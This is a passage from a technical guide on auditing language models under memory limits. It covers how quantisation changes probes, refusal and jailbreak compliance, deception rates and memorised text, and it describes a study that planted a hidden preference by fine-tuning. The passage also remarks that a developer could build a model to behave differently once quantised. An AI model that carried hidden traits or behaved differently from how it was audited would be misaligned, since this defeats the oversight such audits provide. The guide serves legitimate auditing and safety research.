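In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts, this gives 0.982. Varshney compared the direction in the 16-bit model with the directions in two simulated quantised copies. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, so the test detected no rotation. At 4 bits it was 0.965. Directions computed from two halves of the data in the 4-bit copy had an average cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the drop was too large to be explained by sampling, and the direction had rotated. The test could not have detected a drop of less than about 0.01, and it covers only one small model.

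AUROC has a different limitation: it does not detect a uniform shift in probe scores. In a simulation by Varshney, this shift reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55% without changing the AUROC. Refitting only the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the signal had instead weakened relative to the noise, refitting the threshold recovered only 17 to 37%.

The auditor can tell these cases apart by running a paired sample through both versions and fitting a line to the scores:

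score in the copy = a + b × score at 16 bits + error

If b is close to 1 and the errors are small, the copy has only shifted the scores, and adding a to the threshold corrects this. If the errors are large, the copy ranks the inputs differently, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

These results support different claims, depending on where the auditor fits the probe and where it has to work.

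| Option | What a good result supports | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the 16-bit probe and its threshold | The copy can replace the full model for this probe | A uniform shift changes the rate without changing the AUROC |
| Reuse the 16-bit probe, refit the threshold | The original direction still separates the examples in the copy | A new threshold cannot restore a signal lost in noise |
| Fit a new probe to the copy | The property is readable in the copy | The full model may encode it in a different direction |
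| Fit a probe to the copy and test it on 16-bit activations | The property is readable in the full model | The test examples may be too few or too similar |

Auditors often train a new probe on the quantised copy because it is the only version that fits on their card. Streaming lets them test the probe on 16-bit activations as well. On the card from the earlier streaming example, this takes a little over two minutes for 500 prompts of 200 tokens.

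To estimate a rate, it is better to fit the probe at 16 bits. The auditor can train it by streaming a few thousand labelled prompts through the full model, then apply it to the 8-bit copy with a threshold corrected on the paired sample. Much less evidence supports reusing SAEs this way. The successful cases involve strong signals such as toxicity, and Duan's results suggest that weak features become unreliable first.

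### Choosing a precision

An auditor who needs only the earlier layers may not have to quantise at all. Otherwise, the auditor should start with 8 bits. Duan's features, Varshney's refusal direction and Makarov's mean activations all changed far less at 8 bits than at 4. But Phi-2's loss on film reviews shows that 8-bit weights can still cause problems, so the auditor needs a paired sample at either precision.

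Four-bit weights are acceptable for exploration, such as finding prompts that trigger a behaviour or listing layers to examine. The auditor can then confirm each finding on the 16-bit model. A failed search at 4 bits is weak evidence that a property is absent. For causal tests, the auditor can use the 4-bit copy to choose which components to patch, but should run the patches that support the claim on the 16-bit model.

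Most quantisation software can leave chosen parts of a model at 16 bits. The output table, which turns the last vector into token scores, is a good one to keep at 16 bits if the auditor uses those scores, for example to measure the effect of a patch. Chen and colleagues did this in their tests. In the 70B example the table takes 2.1 GB at 16 bits, only about 1 GB more than at 8. Each layer kept at 16 bits instead of 8 adds 0.86 GB.

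Keeping a layer at 16 bits makes sense if the auditor wants to examine its weights, patch its attention heads or take gradients through it. This improves a recording of the residual stream much less, because the layer still receives the errors of all the layers before it. For a probe at layer 60, only the errors in layers 1 to 60 matter, and the software need not load the other 20 layers. An 80 GB card can hold 25 of the 60 layers at 16 bits and 35 at 8 bits, along with the input table, in about 75 GB. It is unclear which 25 to keep at 16 bits, since the errors partly cancel. The auditor can try the first 25 and the last 25 of the 60 on a few hundred prompts, then use whichever option gives activations at layer 60 closer to those of the 16-bit model.

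Two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ in their activations, so the auditor should record the quantisation method, the group size, any example text the method used, the parts left at 16 bits and the software version. For models that the developer itself serves at 4 bits, *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examines how this rounding affects a preference planted by fine-tuning.

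## When the deployed model is itself quantised

Providers often serve models at 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and some developers release the weights already quantised. Earlier sections treated the 16-bit checkpoint as the full model and the quantised copy as a shortcut, but in these cases an auditor who insists on 16 bits may be examining a model that nobody uses.

### Models released at 4 bits

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion parameters, has expert weights in MXFP4, according to its model card. This 4-bit floating-point format uses one scale for each group of 32 weights, so each weight takes 4.25 bits in total. OpenAI applied the rounding during post-training and ran all its own evaluations at the same precision. Kimi (2026), Moonshot AI's model team, trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning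 onward. NVIDIA's catalogue lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 4-bit experts and 8-bit values for the other parameters.

A model described as "4-bit" may store only some of its weights in 4 bits. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI did not convert the attention weights, the router or the input and output tables of gpt-oss-120b to 4 bits. An auditor who rounded every matrix of a similar model to 4 bits would be examining a different model from the deployed one, even though both would be called "4-bit".

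These developers also use quantisation-aware training, which lets the model adapt to the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version that keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights, rounds it to 4 bits for each forward pass, and applies the gradients to the master copy as if no rounding had taken place. The master copy is for training, and DeepSeek never tuned it to work well unrounded.

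An auditor can unpack released MXFP4 weights into bfloat16 without changing them, because bfloat16 can represent every MXFP4 value exactly. This takes almost four times the memory. Kimi K3 would need about 1.5 TB if all its weights were MXFP4, and 5.6 TB at 16 bits. Unpacking does not recover a more precise original, and the unpacked model still differs slightly from the deployed one if the auditor's software computes with 16-bit activations and the provider's rounds them to 8 bits.

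Other companies convert the released weights again. NVIDIA (2026) published a version of Kimi K3 in NVFP4, another 4-bit format, and AMD's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4* uses it for the routed experts. An auditor therefore has to check whether the audit and the deployment use the same quantiser, not just the same number of bits.

### A hidden preference under two quantisers

The clearest evidence that the quantiser matters comes from *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, in which Masud and Shefa implanted a preference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, to prefer pandas and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They kept only clean lists of numbers and fine-tuned two "students", fresh copies of the same model, on 7,500 of them. After training, the students named the panda as their favourite animal although the word never appeared in their training data, an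 effect called subliminal learning. They also trained two control models the same way on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

To measure the preference, Masud and Shefa asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and averaged the probability P that the answer began with "panda". A student's net strength S is its own probability minus the average of the two controls under the same quantiser:

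S = P(student) − mean P(controls)

R = S(quantised) / S(16 bits)

Subtracting the controls removes any change that rounding causes in models without the implanted preference. R is 1 if the preference is as strong after rounding as it was at 16 bits.

They compared NF4 and HQQ (Half-Quadratic Quantization), two 4-bit quantisers that need no example text. Both used groups of 64 weights, covered the same layers and left the output table at 16 bits. Their rounding errors differed in size by about 4%. The table gives a figure for each of the two students, which differ only in their random seed. The last column is for students that learned the preference from text about pandas.

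| Precision | Controls, P | Students trained on numbers, P | Students trained on numbers, R | Students trained on panda text, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| HQQ, 8 bits | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 1.10, 1.03 | 1.03, 1.03 |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 | 0.99, 1.02 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.04, 0.98 |

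At 8 bits the preference barely changed. At 4 bits HQQ strengthened it to about 1.3 times its original value, and NF4 cut it to about 0.3 times. An audit at 16 bits would have given neither an upper nor a lower limit for the deployed model, and an audit of the NF4 copy would have been badly wrong about the HQQ one. (At 3 bits even the original model's answers deteriorated, and at 2 bits it no longer produced words, so lower precisions say little about the preference.)

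Masud and Shefa then tested whether the size of the errors or their arrangement was responsible. They added the 4-bit HQQ error of every weight, this time including the output table, to the 16-bit weights. The unchanged errors gave R values of 1.33 and 1.40, the same as quantising the whole model with HQQ. They then shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, which keeps every error's size but assigns it to a different weight. Four random shuffles gave R values from 0.22 to 1.58, a range that includes the results of both quantisers.

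A first-order approximation shows why the arrangement can matter so much. If gᵢ is the gradient of an output measure M with respect to weight i, and Eᵢ is that weight's rounding error, then

ΔM ≈ Σ gᵢ Eᵢ

Shuffling changes which error multiplies which gradient, so the sum can change sign while the errors stay the same size. The approximation also predicts that reversing the sign of every error reverses the effect. In this experiment, the reversed errors lowered R only to 0.90, a much smaller change than the rise caused by the original errors.

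### The internal signal survived

The weights and activations gave little sign of these changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a particular direction, and HQQ preserved 99.8% of that movement and NF4 99.4%. Masud and Shefa computed an activation direction for the preference at layer 14 by subtracting the original model's mean activation from the student's on 200 neutral prompts. At 4 bits, HQQ preserved more than 93% of this direction's strength. Random noise of the same size preserved about as much, but it lowered the probability of "panda" by 1 to 22 percentage points, while HQQ raised it by up to 16. They did not report the layer-14 direction for NF4, which changed the behaviour most.

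Part of the explanation may be how the model turns its activations into an answer. Fine-tuning did not change the output table, but rounding only that table to 3 bits removed about a third of the students' preference and left the original model's answers almost unchanged.

In an internal audit, evidence that a direction is present can therefore hold across precisions even when the rate of the related behaviour does not. A probe for the panda direction would probably have found it in both the 16-bit model and the HQQ copy, but the auditor could not have learned from the probe's score how often either model answers "panda".

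Students trained on panda text were much more stable. Their R values stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 under all the quantisers tested, a range about five times narrower than for the students trained on numbers. However, Masud and Shefa stopped training on panda text after 9 steps to match the strength of the hidden preference, which took 342 steps to learn. The two kinds of student therefore differ in how far their weights moved as well as in their training data, so the comparison does not establish that hidden preferences are more fragile than open ones.

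The study covers one model, one harmless trait and two random seeds, and it measures only the first token of the answer. That is enough to show that two 4-bit copies can behave very differently, but not how often this happens.

### The same pattern in refusals

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found a similar dependence on the quantiser for ordinary safety training, with no implanted trait. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.2 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognising harm.

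Shuffled errors and random noise of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The real errors changed compliance almost in proportion to their size. Half the error lowered compliance by 5.8 points, and reversing the errors' signs reversed the effect. This fits the first-order formula better than the panda results do. A copy made with AWQ, at the same number of bits per weight, did not show the drop. Neither did Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on personal computers.

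*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In 7 of 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers fell by less than 2 points or improved. With Q4_K_M, the refusal rate, as scored by a judge model, never changed by more than 2.73 points. As with the panda preference, refusal behaviour could change while the associated activation direction stayed nearly the same. That direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the 16-bit direction in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those that refused far less.

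Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often than the 16-bit model, whereas Kaya's default 4-bit copy complied less often. The studies used different prompts and quantisers, so the results do not contradict each other, but an auditor could not have predicted either from the other. Most of this evidence comes from small models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantisers.

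Safety can also change unevenly within one model. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with three quantised copies, using 300 prompts per benchmark and a language model as judge. INT8 and INT4 are 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Measure | Rate at 16 bits | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with requests to deceive | 42.7% | +4.3 | +2.7 | +11.0 |
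| Complies with unsafe requests | 14.7% | −1.3 | −3.7 | +4.3 |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | −3.0 | −5.7 | −1.0 |
| Succeeds at everyday requests | 66.0% | −3.3 | −3.7 | −8.3 |

The INT4 copy became more willing to deceive but followed explicit instructions almost as well as before. The smaller differences are much less certain. Agnihotri and colleagues used one seed and calculated no confidence intervals. If the two sets of 300 answers are treated as independent samples, the margin of error is about 8 points for deception and about 6 for unsafe requests. Only the increase in deception and the loss on everyday requests at INT4 exceed their margins, and the loss barely does. A paired analysis of the same prompts could narrow these margins.

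Their results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show how a damaged model can be mistaken for an unsafe one. At INT4, its measured compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78%, but the researchers classed 42% of its responses as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% at 16 bits. An auditor should therefore check that a quantised model still writes sensible text before interpreting its safety scores.

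### Memorised text

Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word, which matters for audits of privacy and copyright. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured this in three Pythia models, whose developers have published lists of the sequences each one memorised. Sasi gave the model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and counted a success only if it produced the next 32 exactly. The table shows how much of this ability remained after quantisation, relative to the highest precision tested. FP4 is another 4-bit format, whose levels are spaced differently from those of NF4.

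| Model | 8 bits | NF4 | FP4 | Predictive ability kept at NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 97% | 39% | 23% | 71% |
| 410 million | 97% | 27% | 16% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 72% | 55% | 96% |

The last column is the original perplexity divided by the perplexity after quantisation. Every copy lost more of its memorised text than of its general ability to predict text. The NF4 copy of the largest model lost only 4% of its predictive ability but 28% of the memorised sequences, so an auditor who tested only that copy would have underestimated how much memorised text the 16-bit model can reproduce.

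Sasi concludes that the share of memorised text that survives quantisation grows with model size, but the share fell from the smallest model to the middle one before rising. With only three models, the figures are equally consistent with memorised text surviving where quantisation does little damage overall. Either way, a developer cannot rely on 4-bit rounding to remove private text from a model. NF4 and FP4 again give different results despite using the same number of bits.

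### Choosing the reference precision

An auditor who knows which form is deployed should treat that form as the full model and obtain the exact file that the provider runs, since repeating the quantisation may not reproduce it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that the same quantiser produced slightly different weights on a different kind of processor.

The audited copy also has to match the deployed model in how it rounds values other than the weights. A server may round the activations or the key-value cache, and according to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), rounding the cache can make a model less safe even when it still passes standard evaluations. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of the internals of 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, is a good example of how to report a model's quantised form, because it names each published file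 and gives its quantisation settings.

A developer can build a model to behave differently once quantised, so auditors who do not trust the developer cannot rely on a 16-bit audit to establish how the quantised model behaves.

If several forms are deployed, the auditor can do the detailed internal work on one of them, preferably the one with the most users, and run a paired sample through each of the others. A claim of presence extends to every form in which the probe still works. The auditor needs to measure a rate separately in each form and should report all the results, because an average could hide one form that behaves much worse. The auditor also has to repeat causal tests in each form that the claim covers.

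The 4-bit forms deserve most of the effort, but an 8-bit copy makes a useful control. In another of Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies received a different label from the 16-bit model on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates changed by at most about 1 point, so individual changed answers are poor evidence of a real shift. Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts gave a margin of error of about 4 points on the change in the rate, and halving it would take about 1,600 prompts.

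If the auditor does not know the deployed form, they should first ask the provider, since a hosted model's name does not establish which weights or precision the provider is running. Comparing the service's outputs with those of a trusted copy can help. *DiFR* (2025) compared several public providers of Llama 3.1 8B with a 16-bit reference, using about 500,000 tokens from each, and found that some diverged much more than others. Heavy quantisation can cause such a gap, but so can a harmless difference in how the provider formats the chat.

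A close match does not prove that two models are identical either. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a test based on summaries released by the provider usually detected 8-bit models served as 16-bit ones, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it detected fewer than 4% of cases for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answering coding questions.

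Until the provider confirms which form of the model it deploys, the auditor should use the developer's original release, at its native precision, as the reference and limit claims about internals to that file. The auditor can still estimate how often the deployed service shows a behaviour by sending it prompts.

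## Causal tests, lenses and feature dictionaries within a memory budget

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but to find out whether the model uses it, the auditor has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Changing one component at a time takes many runs. A gradient-based estimate replaces most of those runs with a single backward pass, but that pass needs far more memory than a forward pass. Lenses, which translate activations into words, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which translate them into features, also need memory for their own parameters.

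### How many runs exact patching takes

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Patching each of them in turn for one pair of prompts takes 5,200 forward passes, plus one normal run of each prompt. A patch at layer 60 leaves the first 59 layers unchanged, so starting each patched run from the vectors saved at its own layer saves about half the total computation. The table gives rough times for one pair of 100-token prompts on the card from the streaming example.

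| What the auditor patches | Patched runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each head and MLP, at all tokens together | 5,200 | 6 minutes |
| Each head and MLP, at each token separately | 520,000 | 10 hours |
| Each MLP neuron, at all tokens together | 2.3 million | 1.8 days |
| Each MLP neuron, at each token separately | 229 million | 6 months |

The first row takes only six minutes because the patched runs are independent. They can all pass through a layer together, so the software reads the weights from disk only once. The vectors for all 5,200 runs take up 8.5 GB. An auditor who studies whole heads on a few short prompts can therefore patch everything exactly, even on a small GPU.

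Longer prompts, more pairs and smaller units soon make this impractical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. Patching connections between components can be slow even in small models. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, took about five hours on an A100 GPU for one prompt in GPT-2 Large, while two gradient-based methods took less than ten seconds.

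### The first-order estimate

Those gradient-based methods rely on attribution patching. Let h be a component's activation in the normal run, δ the difference between its activation in the other run and h, and M the output measure. The Taylor expansion of M around h is

M(h + δ) = M(h) + ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where ∇M is the gradient at h and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Exact patching measures M(h + δ) − M(h). As *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains, attribution patching keeps only ∇M · δ, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. The auditor subtracts activations at matching positions, so the two prompts have to line up token by token.

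Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which the estimate is much too small. The first is saturation. Attention uses a softmax, which turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, the weight on one is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. Suppose s is 8 in the normal run, which gives a weight of 0.9997, and −2 in the other run, which gives 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at s = 8, with a slope of 0.00034, so the estimated fall is 10 × 0.00034 = 0.0034, about 260 times too small.

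Cancellation causes the other large errors. A component may raise M by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Underestimates are worse for an audit than overestimates, because the auditor may never test a component whose estimate is too low. Exact patching quickly exposes overestimates.

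### Better estimates

To deal with saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. To deal with cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. The 70B example would need 80 backward passes. In their tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, they gained less from the repeated passes when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. An auditor with many pairs can usually skip the repeated passes and make only the attention correction.

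Another remedy for flat regions is to average the gradient along a path between the two inputs, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) proposes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the estimate as

change in M ≈ δ · (1/m) Σ ∇M(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 0 to m − 1

where z and z′ are the token vectors of the normal prompt and the other prompt, and each gradient comes from a run on a blend of the two. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses m = 5, following the recommendation in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. In the attention example, averaging the slopes at scores of −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 gives an estimated fall of 0.96, close to the true 0.88. (In a real model, blending the inputs would not move the score in such even steps.) Five steps take about five times as long as one, but no more memory, because the software can run them one after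 another.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that a single gradient taken at the midpoint usually gave a closer estimate than one taken at the starting point. In the attention example, the gradient at the midpoint, s = 3, gives an estimated fall of 0.45. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from a different backward rule, using the same computational resources as ordinary attribution patching.

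In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead add the quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ. This doesn't require building H, because differentiating the single number ∇M · δ gives Hδ directly. They found that most of the error came from nonlinearities in the rest of the network, and that correcting only for the component's own nonlinearity was worse than no correction. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and correct at each one.

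The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a gift to" with the right name.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
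| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well for Llama on names, but on factual questions it leaves more than 90% of the error after five steps. On Pythia, a single correction more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang state that one correction reduces errors on attention heads by 72 to 90%, but most of the comparisons in their main table show far smaller reductions. No correction is reliable enough to replace exact patching of the components that matter.

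The reliability score, |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|), helps find suspect estimates. On GPT-2, correcting only the components with high scores achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but almost two thirds of the flagged estimates were not that far off. Computing the score takes more memory than attribution patching because it requires a second differentiation, for which the software has to keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass.

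Auditors should check which version of integrated gradients their software uses. One version follows a separate path for every head, which requires thousands of backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for an 8-billion-parameter model. Another version blends the inputs and scores all components together.

### Fitting the backward pass into memory

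A backward pass needs a lot of memory because the derivative of a nonlinear step depends on the value that went into it. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the memory for one layer of a standard transformer in 16-bit training as

s × b × d × (34 + 5as/d) bytes

where s is the number of tokens in each text, b the number of texts, d the width and a the number of attention heads. For one text of 2,048 tokens in a model with a width of 8,192 and 64 heads, the part in brackets is 34 + 80 = 114. Each layer takes 1.91 GB, and 80 layers take 153 GB, more than the 16-bit weights. About 70% of this is for the grids of attention weights.

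Recomputation, also called checkpointing, works here as it does for streamed gradients. It reduces the total to about 4.6 GB, of which 2.7 GB holds the saved inputs to all 80 layers and 1.9 GB holds the one layer being recomputed. It also adds roughly one forward pass. Without weight gradients, a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, so the total time rises by about half.

The formula describes training, so 153 GB is an upper bound for an audit. In a matrix multiplication y = Wx, training stores x to compute the gradient of W, which an audit does not need. The gradient passed back to earlier layers, Wᵀ(∂M/∂y), does not contain x. The formula also includes masks for dropout, which auditors switch off. Newer attention software does not store the grids, and without them the formula gives 46 GB. Llama's layers differ somewhat from the standard ones, and the earlier estimate of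 26 MB per token gives 54 GB for this text.

The auditor also needs the activations from the other prompt. At 16 bits, the outputs of all the heads take another 2.7 GB for 2,048 tokens, as do the MLP outputs. The auditor can keep these in ordinary memory. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software loads that layer's activations, multiplies the differences between the two prompts' activations by the gradients, and keeps one number per head and token.

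This makes gradients practical on hardware that can barely hold the model. An 8-bit copy of the model leaves 9 GB free on an 80 GB card, which is enough for the 4.6 GB but not for the full set of saved tensors.

### From screening to exact patching

Suppose an auditor wants to know which MLP neurons in the 70B example make it comply with a certain kind of request, and has 100 pairs of 100-token prompts. Patching all 2.3 million neurons exactly would take about six months on the card from the streaming example. The auditor can proceed as follows:

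1. Choose M and run a few pairs to check that it differs clearly between the two prompts in each pair.
2. Run attribution patching on all the pairs. Average the absolute values, so that positive effects on some prompts do not cancel negative ones on others.
3. Patch the 1,000 neurons with the largest estimates exactly, along with 1,000 chosen at random from the rest. This takes about four hours.
4. Patch the neurons that pass this test as a group, and then patch everything except them.

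The random neurons in step 3 show how often the screening misses something. If none of them has an effect above the auditor's threshold, the 95% upper limit for the share of missed neurons is about 0.3%, which could still be almost 7,000 neurons in a model this size. The result supports a claim that these particular neurons matter, but is weak evidence that no others do.

Kramár and colleagues check for missed components more efficiently. They patch large random sets of the remaining components and compare the average effect of the sets that contain a given component with the average of those that do not. Each run provides information about every component, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on the effects that the screening missed. The method assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, so it can miss two components that back each other up, where patching either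 alone changes nothing.

A random sample can also improve the estimates for components that the auditor never patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. They patched a small sample of neurons, took the median error and added it to all the unmeasured estimates. They used the rest of the budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% on Gemma 2 9B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

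The median error has to come from a representative sample of neurons. Taking it from the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine tests. The correction made little difference to the shortlist on Gemma, because both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. It is mainly useful to an auditor who needs to know the sizes of many effects.

Learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts is riskier. This reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual questions, but on the names task it increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because their exact measurements came mostly from components with large estimates.

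Step 4 is necessary because accurate estimates for single neurons do not show that the neurons together produce the behaviour. Every result also depends on the choice of the other prompt. For example, a neuron that responds to the subject of a request will show no effect if both prompts have the same subject.

### Why patching is sensitive to low precision

Quantisation frees memory for gradients, but its rounding errors can be larger than the effect of patching one component. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PAHQ* with ACDC, which removes a connection if patching it changes the output by less than a threshold. They used thresholds as low as 0.001. When they converted all the weights and activations of GPT-2 from 32 to 8 bits, ACDC was barely better than chance at finding a known circuit.

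They give two reasons, both due to the 8-bit floating-point format they used. First, a difference can be too small for the format to represent, so it becomes zero. They put the smallest step at 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, although the standard version of the format has some values as small as 0.002. Second, a small difference can vanish when the model adds it to a large number, and the residual stream is a long series of such additions. For example, between 16 and 32 the format contains only even numbers, so 16 + 0.9 rounds to 16.

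PAHQ (Per Attention Head Quantization) computes the head being tested at 32 bits, the other heads at 8 bits and everything outside attention at 16 bits. It converts the heads' outputs to 32 bits before combining them, so that this step doesn't lose the difference caused by the patch. The order of the tests is known in advance, so the software can load the next head's 32-bit weights while the GPU works on the current one.

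The table gives the AUROC for separating connections in the known circuit from the others. The tasks are the names task, comparing two numbers, and writing documentation for Python functions. Time and memory are for GPT-2 on the names task.

| Method | Names | Numbers | Documentation | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC at 32 bits | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 99 minutes | 6.2 GB |
| ACDC at 8 bits | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 28 minutes | 4.2 GB |
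| ACDC with PAHQ | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 21 minutes | 4.2 GB |

A circuit can include most of a known circuit without reproducing the behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite earlier cases in which circuits that overlapped 90% with one drawn up by researchers had a faithfulness of 0% or 51%, so they measured faithfulness too. On the names task, faithfulness was 0.92 for the original method, 0.27 at 8 bits and 0.85 with PAHQ.

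This is good evidence that the precision of the patched component matters, but PAHQ would save little memory on the 70B example. It leaves the MLPs, which hold 82% of each layer's parameters, at 16 bits. Storing only the attention weights at 8 bits would reduce the total from 141 GB to about 129 GB. Wang and colleagues tested only small models, up to GPT-2 XL. They also rounded activations as well as weights, so their 8-bit result does not apply directly to weight-only quantisation.

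The same problem can occur at 16 bits. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so a token score of 20 cannot change by 0.01. The auditor should compute the final scores at 32 bits and run the unpatched prompt several times in different batches. An effect no larger than the differences between those runs cannot be distinguished from noise.

### Lenses

A lens converts a layer's activation into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens needs no training, but it often gives poor results in early layers. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens first passes the activation through a map trained to make the scores resemble the model's final ones.

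At a width of 8,192, a full map has 67 million parameters per layer. Training it with Adam, the usual algorithm, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because it requires storing the parameter, its gradient and two running averages at 32 bits each. One lens fits easily in memory, but lenses at many places in every layer can take up as much memory as the model.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, present a smaller version called OmniLens. Its map is

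L = I + (α/r) BA

where I is the identity matrix, α is a fixed scale, A has r rows of length d, and B has d rows of length r. With r = 64, the map and its offset have 1.06 million parameters at this width, a reduction of 98.4%. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 of these lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering six places in every layer and two more. The table compares their memory with that of full maps and of an SAE with 131,072 features.

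| Instrument | Parameters | To run at 16 bits | To train with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482 full lenses | 32 billion | 65 GB | 518 GB |
| 482 OmniLens lenses | 0.51 billion | 1.0 GB | 8.2 GB |
| One SAE with 131,072 features | 2.1 billion | 4.3 GB | 34 GB |

Training also requires memory for the token scores. OmniLens can reduce this by comparing the lens with the model on only the k most likely tokens. With k = 256, this cut peak memory on GPT-2 from 16.3 GB to 4.7 GB. The method works well in late layers but poorly in early ones. A second method adds a weighted random sample of the remaining tokens, so the result is correct on average. It needed 8.2 GB and came much closer to full training in the early layers.

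The smaller lenses only approximate the full ones. On GPT-2, the two kinds gave the same most likely token 89% of the time at the last layer, but only 70% of the time on average over all layers. Pettyjohn and colleagues had no full lenses for the 70B model to compare with, but their smaller lenses detected prompt injections on that model better than the logit lens did. On one set of science questions, for example, their lenses had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the logit lens.

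An auditor can train a lens without keeping the whole model in memory. Besides the saved activations, training needs only the model's last vectors, its final normalisation step and its output table, which takes 2.1 GB in the 70B example. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that a lens trained on English text and one trained on Chinese text can indicate different languages for the same activation, so the choice of training text matters.

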